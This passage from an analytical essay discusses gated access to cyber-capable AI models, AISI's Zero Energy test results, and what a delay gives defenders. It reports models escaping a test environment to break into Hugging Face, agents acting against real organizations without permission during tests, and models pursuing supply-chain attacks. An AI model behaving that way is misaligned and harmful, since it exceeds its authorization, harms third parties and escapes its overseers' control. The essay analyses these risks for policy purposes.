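There seems to be no comparable public case of an approved customer attacking others, or of a thief using a stolen trusted-access account. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims usually can't tell which model helped an attacker, and the laboratories and their customers hold the records that might show it.

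Attackers can also try the public models, and testers have got past the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the safeguards hold back

AISI's latest test gives some idea of what an attacker would gain by getting past OpenAI's safeguards completely. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network, Zero Energy, that is much harder to attack than The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted way in.

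The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include software that monitors individual computers for attacks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for administrators. Each model started on an attacking computer with a network connection but no login. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

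| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

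Several conditions made the attack easier than it should have been. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user can do. No human or AI defenders responded to alarms. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September onward. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

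Other conditions make the comparison with real companies uncertain. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, which most organizations rely on. It also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, both of which often help intruders. AISI thinks the models might have done better with improved tools, a larger budget or a person steering them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

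The results still support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", because a capability that costs a few hundred dollars per attack would be valuable to many criminals. AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for an open-weight model, but Kimi K3's single success on the much easier network suggests that open-weight models were far from this level in July.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite", in tests of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

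### When the model goes beyond its instructions

Vetting can at best establish that users are honest, and it does not stop a model from doing more than they asked. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from both misuse and misalignment (behavior that departs from what people intended).

AI models, not a human intruder, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. Booz Allen says a model discovered new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. The Decoder identifies the attackers as OpenAI models and reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort. OpenAI's August announcement refers to the incident as "exploiting Hugging Face" and says that neither GPT-5.6-Cyber nor any other model the company was then planning to release took part. During the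 same incident, frontier models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Anthropic disclosed this about its own models in July. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, and did not need the advanced exploit skills that gating is mainly meant to restrict.

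During one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software or services that the targets rely on. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

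These incidents happened in tests by developers and evaluators, so they do not show how often models overstep for approved customers. But penetration testers also give models offensive tasks with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI has made alignment training a priority for future Daybreak models. The risk of overstepping grows with the number of people running such models, even if all of them are honest, so it should be weighed against the benefits of wider access for defenders.

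### What is a delay worth?

The laboratories answer many of these problems by saying that gating only has to delay attackers. OpenAI says defenders have a "narrowing window to prepare", and AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time.

On this view, an occasional leak does not defeat the policy if most attackers still have to wait. The delay has value only if defenders use it, though, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on their speed. Suppose that defenders learn of a set of flaws on the day a gated model appears, and that they fix the same proportion of the remaining flaws each month. The share they fix before attackers get an equivalent model is

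1 − 0.5^(length of the delay ÷ time needed to fix half the flaws)

For the two ends of AISI's estimate, this gives:

| Time needed to fix half the flaws | Fixed after a 4-month delay | Fixed after a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% |

For slow defenders, three more months of delay raise the share from 21% to 33%. If they worked as fast as the quicker group, it would rise to 60% without any extra delay. Volunteer maintainers are probably closer to the slow case, since they had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November.

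The calculation ignores that users have to install a patch before it protects them, that attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and that programmers keep adding new flaws. On the other hand, fixing the most dangerous flaws first would make a short delay worth more than these percentages suggest.

Some defenders have used the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

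The delay also starts again with each new model. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, a delay of 4 to 7 months leaves attackers with models that can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best gated models can. Defenders with access would keep that advantage while the gap lasted, but they would face stronger attackers every few months.

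Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can, which is a further argument for delay. AI systems that defend a network automatically are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, giving everyone the same model at the same time would probably help attackers first. The argument is weaker where gating also excludes defenders. A hospital without approved access benefits from the delay only through patches that others write, or by improving its ordinary security in the meantime.

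### What can attack data show?

Discoveries of software flaws surged in 2026, and software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported in September that attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. The two observations are compatible if attackers used AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway, or if they mostly targeted old weaknesses. The rise began soon after Artex appeared, which fits the view that attackers had needed a convenient harness more than a better model. But Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, so the effects of Artex and Kimi K3 can't be separated by timing.

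Attackers may have had little use for the restricted help. Sanabria (2026) wrote in September, in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that the use of previously unknown flaws had not increased. In Sanabria's view, opportunistic attackers don't need them because years-old flaws still work.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026. This doesn't show that gating held them back, because nobody knows what the share would have been if the laboratories had answered everyone. Faster patching could also keep the share low, as could a flood of minor flaws that no attacker would bother with. The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the share stays low. If recorded vulnerabilities doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, a constant 1.4% share would mean 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700.
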